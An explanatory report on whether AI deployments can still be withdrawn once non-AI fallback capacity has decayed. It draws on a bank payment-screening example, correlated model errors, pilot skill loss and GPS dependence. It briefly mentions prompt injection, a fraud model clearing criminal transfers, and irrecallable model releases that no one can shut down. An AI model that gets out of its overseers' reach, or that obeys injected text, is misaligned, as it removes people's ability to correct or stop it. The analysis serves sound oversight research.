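# Loss of non-AI fallback capacity and whether AI deployments can still be withdrawn

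## What it means to be able to withdraw an AI system

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it out of use while keeping the service it supports running. This is harder than switching the system off, which anyone with the right password or contract can do. A hospital, bank or ministry can carry on without the system only if people who still have the skill, older systems that still run, or another supplier can take over the work. As organisations hand more work to AI, some of these alternatives disappear, often without anyone deciding that they should.

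Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to screen its outgoing payments for fraud and money laundering, and its engineers discover one morning that the model has been clearing a whole class of criminal transfers. The head of compliance wants the model off by noon, but wages and rents still have to go out that afternoon. Years ago, the bank did this screening with a rules engine, a program that applied a fixed list of written checks, and a team of analysts who reviewed what it flagged. If both are still in place, the bank can turn off the model and keep screening payments, with some disruption. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a similar bank that scrapped its rules engine once the model was running and kept no other non-AI path, so it would lose the service if it lost the model.

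A flaw is one of several reasons to withdraw an AI system. An attacker may have learned to steer it with instructions hidden in the text it reads (prompt injection). A government may intervene, as in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from all customers. The supplier may go bankrupt or retire the model, or the owner may decide the system is no longer worth the cost. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what withdrawn systems leave behind, describes two cases in which the system itself was flawed. Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool that had learned, from ten years of mostly male hires, to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had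 wrongly accused about 26,000 families.

### Another supplier, or no AI at all

In a supplier swap, another AI system takes over the work, whereas in a return to non-AI work, people or non-AI systems do. Only the return uses fallback capacity, which is the people, skills, equipment and procedures that could do the work without the AI system. Shelby makes the same distinction when classifying a firm's AI dependencies. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model in acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could drop back to a reduced or manual path, and "irreducible" if it has no viable fallback.

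Swapping one supplier's model for another's works when the problem is confined to one supplier, such as a bankruptcy, an outage or an order against a single company, and it is then usually the cheaper option. It doesn't work when the problem lies in something that all the leading models share. If a bank's model clears criminal transfers because of a weakness common to every current model, a rival's product will clear them too.

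Rival models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is a problem for anyone planning to replace a leading model, because the obvious replacement is another leading model, which will probably share many of its errors.

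A careful buyer can probably find a second supplier whose failures are partly independent of the first's, as the evidence in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests. The study covered 38 models and measured how well the raw text of two models' answers compresses together, a rough gauge of how alike the processes behind the answers are. It then measured how much the same pairs agreed on wrong answers across ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most agreement possible. The pairs with the most similar text averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086, so dissimilar models had about half as much overlap in their failures but were not fully independent.

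Different models also appear to make similar errors in programming and forecasting. In an experiment that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

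Shared wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence of shared defects that would force a withdrawal. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* provides at least one direct example. It reports a security weakness common to the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A software company could not have escaped that weakness by switching among those four suppliers.

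### When withdrawal is possible, and at what price

Whether a return to non-AI work can succeed depends on how much service people need and how soon. Minimum service is the lowest level of output that the people who depend on a service can tolerate. The tolerable outage is the longest time the service can stay below that minimum before serious harm follows. The restoration time is how long the fallback takes to reach minimum service after the order to withdraw. British financial regulators already require something close to the tolerable outage. According to Shelby, firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the maximum disruption it can bear, and show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions.

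If the AI system has to stop at once, restoring the fallback must take less time than the longest tolerable outage. If the system can keep running for a while, operators can build up the fallback in the meantime without letting output fall below the minimum.

Some invented numbers for the bank illustrate the difference. It sends 300,000 payments a day. Its customers could get by if only the 60,000 most urgent went out, and could tolerate fewer than that for two days. An analyst can check 400 payments a day by hand, so this minimum service takes 150 analysts. The bank still employs 40 who know how, enough to clear 16,000 payments a day, and can train ten more a week. It would need eleven weeks to reach 150, far longer than the two days its customers can tolerate, so a sudden stop would fail badly. The outage cost is the output and welfare lost when a system stops suddenly, given whatever fallback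 exists. On the first day alone, it would include the harm from 284,000 late payments. If the bank had kept its old rules engine in working order, with a restart time of six hours, the same order to stop would have caused only minor disruption.

Now suppose that the flaw is mild enough for the model to keep running under close watch while the bank trains its analysts. The bank pays 110 extra salaries, and its customers notice nothing. This withdrawal is costly, meaning that the decision-maker has the means to carry out a plan, usually in stages, that maintains minimum service. Withdrawal is practically impossible if no plan within the decision-maker's means maintains minimum service, as when the bank must stop using the model today and can neither borrow analysts nor find a sound replacement model. A withdrawal that is practically impossible for the bank alone may be only costly for a state,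 which can second staff from other banks or suspend payment deadlines by decree.

Withdrawal is strictly impossible when no plan would work, however much was spent on it. The clearest case is an irrecallable release, in which the developer cannot retrieve or disable the copies, such as a model that anyone may download and run. The bank can delete its own copy, and its restoration time starts then. But nobody can take the model out of use everywhere, because a withdrawal order works only on people who choose to obey it or can be made to. The model as a whole therefore has no restoration time.

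### How fallback capacity disappears

The bank in the example lost most of its fallback when it let its analysts go. Other ways of losing it differ in how fast and how visible they are.

- People stop practising. Skill decay is the loss of an ability a person once had, through lack of practice, and it can happen to someone who still has the job title and the desk.
- Owners scrap the equipment. This can take an afternoon, and it at least leaves a record.
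- Know-how leaves with the people who had it. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and never fully write down, so a shelf of manuals does not preserve it.
- Nobody trains juniors. The training pipeline is the flow of juniors through the work that turns them into experts. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that AI tools which speed up senior engineers can hurt younger ones, who learn by working alongside experts.
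- Demand outgrows what the fallback could carry. If the bank's minimum doubles to 120,000 payments a day, it needs 300 analysts and its restoration time rises from eleven weeks to twenty-six, although none of the forty has forgotten anything.
- Copies of the system spread beyond recall. The fallback itself may be intact in this case, but the system goes on running elsewhere whatever its developer decides.

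Some of these losses are much harder to undo than to incur. This is called hysteresis, where the conditions needed to reverse a change differ from those that caused it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) builds hysteresis into a mathematical model in which skills recover far more slowly than they are lost.

People have long observed that automation erodes the human skills needed to take over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which drew on process plants and flight decks, considered the usual arrangement in which a machine runs the process and a person stands by to take over. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator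 also tends to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching cannot replace practice, since this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on the results. The automated plants of the time seemed to work well under human supervision, but their supervisors were former manual operators. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

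Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, though she acknowledged that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has anticipated. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators. A firm might skip that expense because the training looks more wasteful the better the system runs.

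### Knowing too late

Three years before Bainbridge's paper, David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Instead of trying to foresee everything, Collingridge advised making choices that are easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open, taking small steps, and monitoring how much it would cost to correct a mistake and how long it would take. The restoration time is a similar measure.

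Genus and Stirling also report two criticisms, neither of which removes the basic difficulty. Some later writers found the split between an early and a late stage too simple, since people keep reshaping a technology while they adopt it. Collingridge also said little about who should have a say in such decisions or how they would get it.

Collingridge listed four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle. An AI service has almost none of these features for the firm that buys it. The buyer builds nothing and may be able to cancel at short notice, so adopting the service looks easy to reverse. It is hard to reverse because staff lose skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge described, and no contract or balance sheet records that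 loss.

### The right to switch off and the ability to do so

A decision-maker can therefore hold every formal power over an AI system and still be unable to withdraw it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this point about organisations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but lack a workable alternative. They add that a fallback helps only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. Dependence can also make controllers unwilling to withdraw a system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but don't, because revenue, a critical service, powerful backers or their own reputations depend on it.

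The law deals mostly with the formal side of withdrawal. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Perez also found that neither the AI instruments nor the existing continuity rules for American hospitals, power companies and banks require anyone to be able to deliver the service without AI after a system is stopped. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum of non-AI capacity, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

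A written fallback plan does not guarantee that an AI system can be withdrawn. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the manual process behind it has deteriorated or disappeared, even if the firm's register still lists it, and holds that human oversight counts as a safeguard only if there are staff who can still do the work and who practise it often enough. Shelby's example is a customer-service chatbot backed by a staffed call centre. The fallback works until someone notices that the call centre is mostly idle and cuts it.

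Fallback capacity is therefore worth watching as a warning sign. A legal right to switch off an AI system does not weaken with time, and a stop button that worked last year will probably work today. But staff can lose the skill to do the work themselves, and the quality of the service will not reveal the loss while the system performs well. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". That seems too pessimistic for an organisation that checks, since it can count the people who still know the work and time a rehearsal without the system. As Frimpong stresses, switching the system off does not bring the skills back, so the count has to come before the order to withdraw.

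A missing fallback matters where the service cannot pause for as long as a rebuild would take, and where a replacement from another supplier might have the same flaw. In other cases, going without a fallback can be reasonable, because keeping spare analysts costs money every month.

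## Manual flying skills after decades of autopilot

Airline pilots are probably the best-studied example of people who stand by while a machine does work they trained for. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the automation on a modern airliner. The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls. The flight director calculates the control movements needed to follow the route and displays them for a pilot flying by hand to follow. A flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. An alerting system monitors for failures and recommends responses to many of them.

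Pilots program the route, check the computer's work against their charts and usually fly the take-off and landing by hand. Automation is used for about 90% of flight time, according to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate quoted in a US government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*.

When the automation disconnects, the crew must take over at once. One pilot has to hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady while the other works out what has failed, and together they have to keep track of where they are. The longest tolerable outage can be less than a minute, so the only useful fallback is a skill the crew already has.

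### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover its flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, then reconstructed the end of the flight almost second by second. Shortly after 2:00 UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over at 35,000 feet.

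- At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls dropped into a backup mode that doesn't prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up.
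- Over the next few seconds he swung the sidestick from stop to stop to level the wings, and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which at that height it could do only by losing speed.
- At 2:10:16, the other co-pilot remarked that they had lost the speeds. He soon noticed the climb too, and asked his colleague several times to descend. The colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.
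- By 2:10:36, the left-hand speed display was working again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft had lost about 50 knots.
- At 2:10:51, the stall warning began to sound, and it went on for 54 seconds. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
- At about 2:11:42, the captain came back. The aircraft was soon dropping at 10,000 feet a minute. The measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning, and it stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling up again.
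- At 2:14:28, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

The original fault was modest. Even in the backup mode, the aircraft would have more or less held its height by itself, and the pilot needed only gentle corrections to keep the wings level. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was based on setting a known pitch and thrust.

The BEA's findings only partly support skill decay as an explanation for the accident. The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they could not have lost those skills through disuse. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions while qualifying on the smaller A320, at around 10,000 feet and with the stall announced in advance. The BEA also cited the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, poor coordination between the co-pilots,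 and a cockpit that did not clearly show that the airspeeds disagreed. The flight director kept disappearing and coming back, and at times its cues favoured raising the nose.

The BEA questioned the assumption in pilot training that a pilot who learns early on to recognise a stall will still do so years later, with almost no exposure in between. It also cited an internal Air France review that found the handling skills of long-haul pilots, and of those the airline had trained from scratch, "sometimes poor". It did not treat this crew as unusually bad. In earlier incidents, other crews had tended to dismiss the same warning as false.

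Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, had no comparable fault. The pilot flying the Boeing 777 had unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer held the plane's speed, and the crew noticed too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed. It also criticised the complexity of the automation and recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often.

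### What pilots keep and what they lose

Two accidents can't show how well pilots in general would cope. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator session of about five hours. They wanted to assess hand-eye skills separately from thinking skills, as Mengelkoch and colleagues had done in 1971 with pilots who stopped flying for four months. The pilots in the 1971 study could still scan their instruments and work the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

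The pilots' hand-eye skills again held up well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When the 16 pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 under full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worst at holding speed while breaking off a landing and climbing away, missing 14 of the 64 speeds they were meant to hold by hand.

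The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do and none still practised. Fifteen could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misidentified the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots mostly remembered how to work the equipment, but they made serious errors because they failed to check the chart and work out what to do next.

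Finally, the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, much as ice had done on Air France 447, and disabled the alerts that would have identified the failure. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. Fifteen still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight of them triggered it between four and thirteen times. Unlike the Air France crew, most lowered the nose at the first warning, and all but one eventually diagnosed the problem. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

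The experiment had only sixteen volunteers, and without their earlier scores it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. One finding hints that disuse was to blame. The researchers asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing retain more of their thinking skills. Alternatively, weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate.

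A larger experiment by Haslbeck and Hoermann, *Flying the Needles* (2016), was less reassuring about the hand-eye skills. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the flight director, and measured how far each drifted from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study of how pilots move the sidestick, also linked fine control to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

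The two results are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured precision, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise without making an error that Casner and colleagues would count. Casner and colleagues also warned that their finding might not hold for pilots with weaker initial training. All 16 pilots in their study had learned to fly without the automation, experience that Bainbridge worried later generations would lack.

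Pilots are poor judges of their own decline. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but performed below the standard for an airline transport licence. An organisation's staff may likewise overestimate their ability when asked whether they could still do the work by hand.

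### What regulators require

After Air France 447, the BEA asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require pilots to practise regularly recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. The United States now requires airline pilots to fly a set of manoeuvres by hand in a full flight simulator, during initial training and at intervals afterwards. These include slow flight, recovery from a full stall, a bounced landing and the loss of reliable airspeed, in which the pilot must ignore the false readings and fly by pitch and power alone. The United States, Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago described these rules in *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a 2019 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The four countries complained that ICAO's standards left out many of the manoeuvres.

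Regulators recommend hand-flying practice on ordinary passenger flights but do not require it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency still listed as active in October 2025, encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and occasionally perhaps an entire flight. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises too well for the results to reflect their underlying skill. The BEA had raised the same problem with simulator training, where pilots knew roughly which failure was coming.

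European regulators are more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots can safely practise manual flying during commercial flights, and concludes that the problem does not currently justify a binding directive. Barsanti's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP)* (2026) records that the panel still had "automation dependency" on its list of topics in 2025. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an ICAO working group has found that training has not kept up with cockpit technology and that many pilots rely too much on automation.

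Airlines apply this advice very differently. According to EASA, some European operators require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the airlines' trade association in which only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions.

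Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a more recent survey of just over twenty airlines, presented by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani. About 30% of the airlines admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Some respondents said that pilots avoid practising because the airline's flight-data monitoring might flag a clumsy approach. The sample is small and "crisis" is a strong word, but it seems that monitoring meant to catch unsafe flying can also discourage practice that would make pilots safer.

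### Safer flights, weaker pilots

EASA credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement in flight safety, and the four states that wrote to ICAO in 2019 said that it had enhanced safety while probably eroding manual skill. These are regulators' judgements, and automation's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that improved over the same decades. But automation can improve safety even as it erodes manual skill, so the erosion doesn't mean that airlines should have kept the autopilot off.

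Suppose, using invented numbers, that well-practised crews flying by hand have five accidents per million flights. Automation cuts this to one, even counting the flights on which a rusty crew mishandles a disconnection. If those rusty crews had to fly every flight by hand, they would have twenty. The safety record shows the fivefold improvement, but not that withdrawing the automation would now cause four times as many accidents as there were before it was installed.

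Accident statistics are also weak evidence that pilots' manual skills have declined. The 2019 ICAO paper reports that manual flying errors caused or contributed to 92% of the accidents worldwide between 2009 and 2016 that involved control of the flight path. This shows that hand-flying matters when things go wrong, but not that pilots had become worse at it. The figure also leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

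Aviation has preserved only part of its fallback, mainly the ability of one crew to land one aircraft safely after a failure. Nobody rehearses a month in which the whole industry flies without flight management computers, and the navigation errors in the NASA simulator suggest that such a month would go badly. None of these experiments tested whether the compulsory manoeuvres work. The case for them rests on the finding that recent practice predicts skill, and on the gap in the Air France crew's training.

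### Which other occupations could do the same

Aviation could make practice compulsory more easily than most fields because pilots need a licence, and regulators can make it depend on recent experience. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who goes six months without instrument flying loses the right to do it. One of the Air France co-pilots had flown the outbound leg to Rio to keep his rating current. But pilots can meet this kind of rule with little manual flying. That co-pilot had logged 204 hours in the previous six months but only nine landings, and the hours in between would have been mostly on autopilot.

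Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air, and because cockpits of the same aircraft type are nearly identical, one simulator can serve many crews. There are also fairly few pilots, and they work for a limited number of airlines, so regulators can supervise their training. Even so, the BEA calculated that French inspectors observed only about one in 4,000 Air France flights.

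Airlines' biggest advantage may be that they still employ pilots. An airline pays at least two on every flight whether or not the autopilot works, so a drill adds only the expense of simulator time and a few days off the roster. The bank that replaced its payment analysts with a model would have to pay for both the analysts and the drills.

Of the occupations that might hand work to AI, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators are probably the most like pilots. They hold licences, there are relatively few of them, and they already train on simulators. Doctors share some of these features. A radiologist could practise cheaply on old scans with known diagnoses, but doctors rarely have to show that they can still read scans unaided to keep their licences, and those who use AI already show signs of losing skill.

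Most software developers, translators and customer service staff don't need a licence to work, and they have too many employers for anyone to inspect. Employers could still run drills. The bank's remaining analysts, for example, could spend a day each month screening an old batch of payments by hand and checking their results against the correct answers on file. But a bank that did this alone would bear a cost its competitors avoided, whereas the simulator rules apply to every US airline.

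## Dependence on GPS and the cost of losing it

Regulators can check whether a pilot still flies well by hand, but almost nobody checks how users of satellite navigation would manage without it, and many organisations don't know how much they rely on it. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which has been fully operational since 1995 and is free for anyone to use. Russia, Europe and China have similar systems, called GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou. Drivers and ships' crews use the satellites to find their way, while phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use them mainly for timing.

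### How a navigation system became a clock

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position along with the exact time the message left. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a receiver can convert the signal's delay into a distance. But an ordinary receiver has a cheap clock, and an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) would throw the distance off by 300 metres. The receiver therefore listens to four satellites and solves four equations of this form:

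measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × error in the receiver's clock)

The four unknowns are the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. Solving for the clock error lets the receiver correct its clock, so a receiver that computes its position also gives the time to within about 10 nanoseconds.

American phone companies adopted this clock largely because it was cheap, according to *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AT&T used to time the national network from one group of caesium atomic clocks in Missouri. After the government broke up its monopoly in 1984, the new companies didn't want to depend on a competitor's clock. In the 1990s, a caesium clock cost $40,000 to $60,000 and a good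 GPS receiver about $10,000. One expert told the researchers that the industry hadn't needed GPS but used it because it was available and cheap.

Mobile networks later came to depend on GPS for timing. The clocks at neighbouring base stations must match to within a few microseconds for the network to hand a moving caller from one to the next. By the end of 2016, the United States had more than 308,000 base stations, most with fairly cheap backup clocks. A backup clock's "holdover" is how long it stays accurate enough without the satellites.

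Power companies use GPS time to compare the alternating current at distant points of the grid at the same instant, which helps them reduce losses and keep the system stable. Banks and exchanges use it to timestamp trades, so that each customer pays the price that applied at that moment.

### The end of Loran

Before GPS, ships and aircraft could find their position with Loran, a system of powerful low-frequency radio signals sent from tall masts on land. The Allies built it during the Second World War. At the height of the Cold War it covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). The later version, Loran-C, was accurate to between 18 and 90 metres, while GPS is accurate to a few metres. An enhanced version, eLoran, also carries a time message and is accurate to between 8 and 20 metres. Its signal is much stronger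 than one from a satellite thousands of kilometres away, so it is much harder to jam.

The US government extended Loran-C across the whole mainland by 1990, but within four years it was unsure whether to keep the system. According to O'Connor and colleagues, phone companies responded by investing more in GPS equipment, which left fewer users to argue for Loran. The Coast Guard stopped broadcasting in February 2010 (the RTI study gives the year as 2007) and demolished a 1,350-foot mast at Port Clarence, Alaska, that April.

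Britain had gone further towards a modern replacement. Its lighthouse authorities opened an eLoran service for ships off the east coast in 2014, but ships needed signals from masts in several countries to fix their position. When France and Norway decided to close their masts, Britain ended the service at the end of 2015. The mast at Anthorn in Cumbria kept sending a time signal, but ships cannot fix their position from a single mast.

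In 2006 the US Navy dropped training in celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun and stars. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Naval Academy in 2015. The skill was easier to recover because the country still had teachers and textbooks. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it for their licences. Under a clear sky, a practised navigator can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is accurate enough for crossing an ocean, but celestial navigation can't guide a ship into a harbour in fog or replace GPS as the time source for a phone network.

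### Building it again

In October 2023, the British government said it would develop a proposal for a national eLoran system. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, gave the start of 2028 as the target for a first service and 2030 for full operation, but warned that neither date was a firm commitment. Even if the programme keeps to schedule, Britain will have taken more than six years from the announcement to fully restore a service it had already been running, while the backup clocks in phone masts last only a day or two without GPS.

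Few firms still make the equipment. In January 2026, the department bought £200,000 of prototype timing receivers from Chronos Technology, which the department's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) calls the only supplier developing a suitable system. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* announced a separate £6 million contract for a portable eLoran system, which the ministry hopes to have ready by April 2028. In November 2026, the ministry's research laboratory asked suppliers for equipment that could keep time to within 30 nanoseconds for 12 hours without any outside signal, according to *RFI* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for GPS backups.

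China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea still run Loran, and South Korea plans three more eLoran stations because of North Korean interference with GPS, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a proposal for a Canadian system. In the United States, a 2018 law called for a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress provided the money. A House subcommittee was still taking evidence on the options in June 2026, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026).

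### Putting a price on an outage

Governments considering a backup want to know what an outage would cost. In its simplest form, the calculation adds up the output lost on each day, after subtracting whatever the fallback supplies:

outage cost = (Y₁ − F₁) + (Y₂ − F₂) + … + (Y_T − F_T)

Here Y is the value of what users would normally produce or enjoy in a day, F is the value of what they can still manage with their fallback, and T is the number of days. A fuller version adds the extra expense of running the fallback and subtracts any work users catch up on later. Y can come from ordinary economic statistics, but F usually has to come from expert judgement because nobody has seen the outage happen.

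The RTI study applied this approach to a 30-day outage, the length chosen by the US Department of Commerce. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese satellites would fail too and that nobody could revive Loran in time. After consulting nearly 200 experts, they estimated a loss of about $30 billion, or $1 billion a day, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. They advise treating the estimate as a rough order of magnitude.

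They also estimated how much GPS had benefited each industry since the 1980s, compared with a world where older systems such as Loran-C had stayed in use.

| Sector | Benefit of GPS up to 2017 ($ billion) | Loss in a 30-day outage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 686.0 | 9.8 |
| Vehicle fleets | 325.2 | 4.1 |
| Phone apps and other location services | 215.7 | 2.9 |
| Surveying | 48.1 | 0.3 |
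| Offshore oil and gas | 45.9 | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Mining | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Agriculture | 5.8 | 15.1 (planting season only) |
| Shipping, fishing and boating | Negligible | 10.4 |
| Finance | Negligible | Negligible |

The estimated daily loss to telecommunications rises as a GPS outage continues. Seven experts described how the mobile network would deteriorate as its backup clocks drifted, and the researchers averaged their answers and applied the result to the industry's daily revenue of about $550 million. The loss is $37 million on the first day, $296 million on the tenth and $431 million on the thirtieth. The first week costs $1.2 billion in total. Multiplying the 30-day daily average by seven would overstate this at $2.3 billion.

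Other losses shrink over time because people adapt. Suppose a courier firm normally delivers £10 million worth of parcels a day. On the first day without satellites, its drivers manage 40% of that, and they improve by ten percentage points a day until they reach 90%. The firm loses £22 million in the first week and £45 million over 30 days. It would lose £180 million over the same 30 days if its drivers did not improve.

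The cost of an outage to farming depends mostly on the season. American farmers use GPS to steer tractors and to vary the amount of seed and fertiliser across a field, and many crops have a planting window of only about 15 days. Experts thought a spring outage would reduce yields on affected farms by an average of 17%. For maize, O'Connor and colleagues multiplied that 17% by the 83% of the crop grown with GPS-guided methods and by annual sales of $60.6 billion, for a loss of about $8.5 billion. The loss across six crops came to $15.1 billion, which raises the national total from $30 billion to $45 billion. But individual experts' guesses ranged from 5% to 50%, which would put the six-crop loss anywhere from about $4 billion to $44 billion.

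### The British estimates

The consultancy London Economics has produced two estimates for the British government of what a satellite navigation outage would cost. The first, *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. Of this, £1.7 billion was lost economic output and £3.5 billion was lost benefit to users, according to GeoConnexion's *Loss of GNSS services could cost UK £1bn daily, says new report*. Most of the loss would therefore not appear in the national accounts.

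Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, updated the work for a seven-day outage of all satellite navigation in a typical week of 2019. The loss came to £7.6 billion:

- Emergency services accounted for £3.5 billion. Call handlers would struggle to locate callers and dispatchers would lose track of their vehicles, so responses would slow and the services would need more staff.
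- Road users would lose £1.7 billion, mostly through slower journeys. Congestion would also delay drivers who don't use satellite navigation.
- Shipping and ports would lose £1.5 billion, mainly because automatic cranes would stop.
- Aviation would lose only £4 million, thanks to its other navigation equipment, and finance nothing, because its backup clocks would outlast the week.

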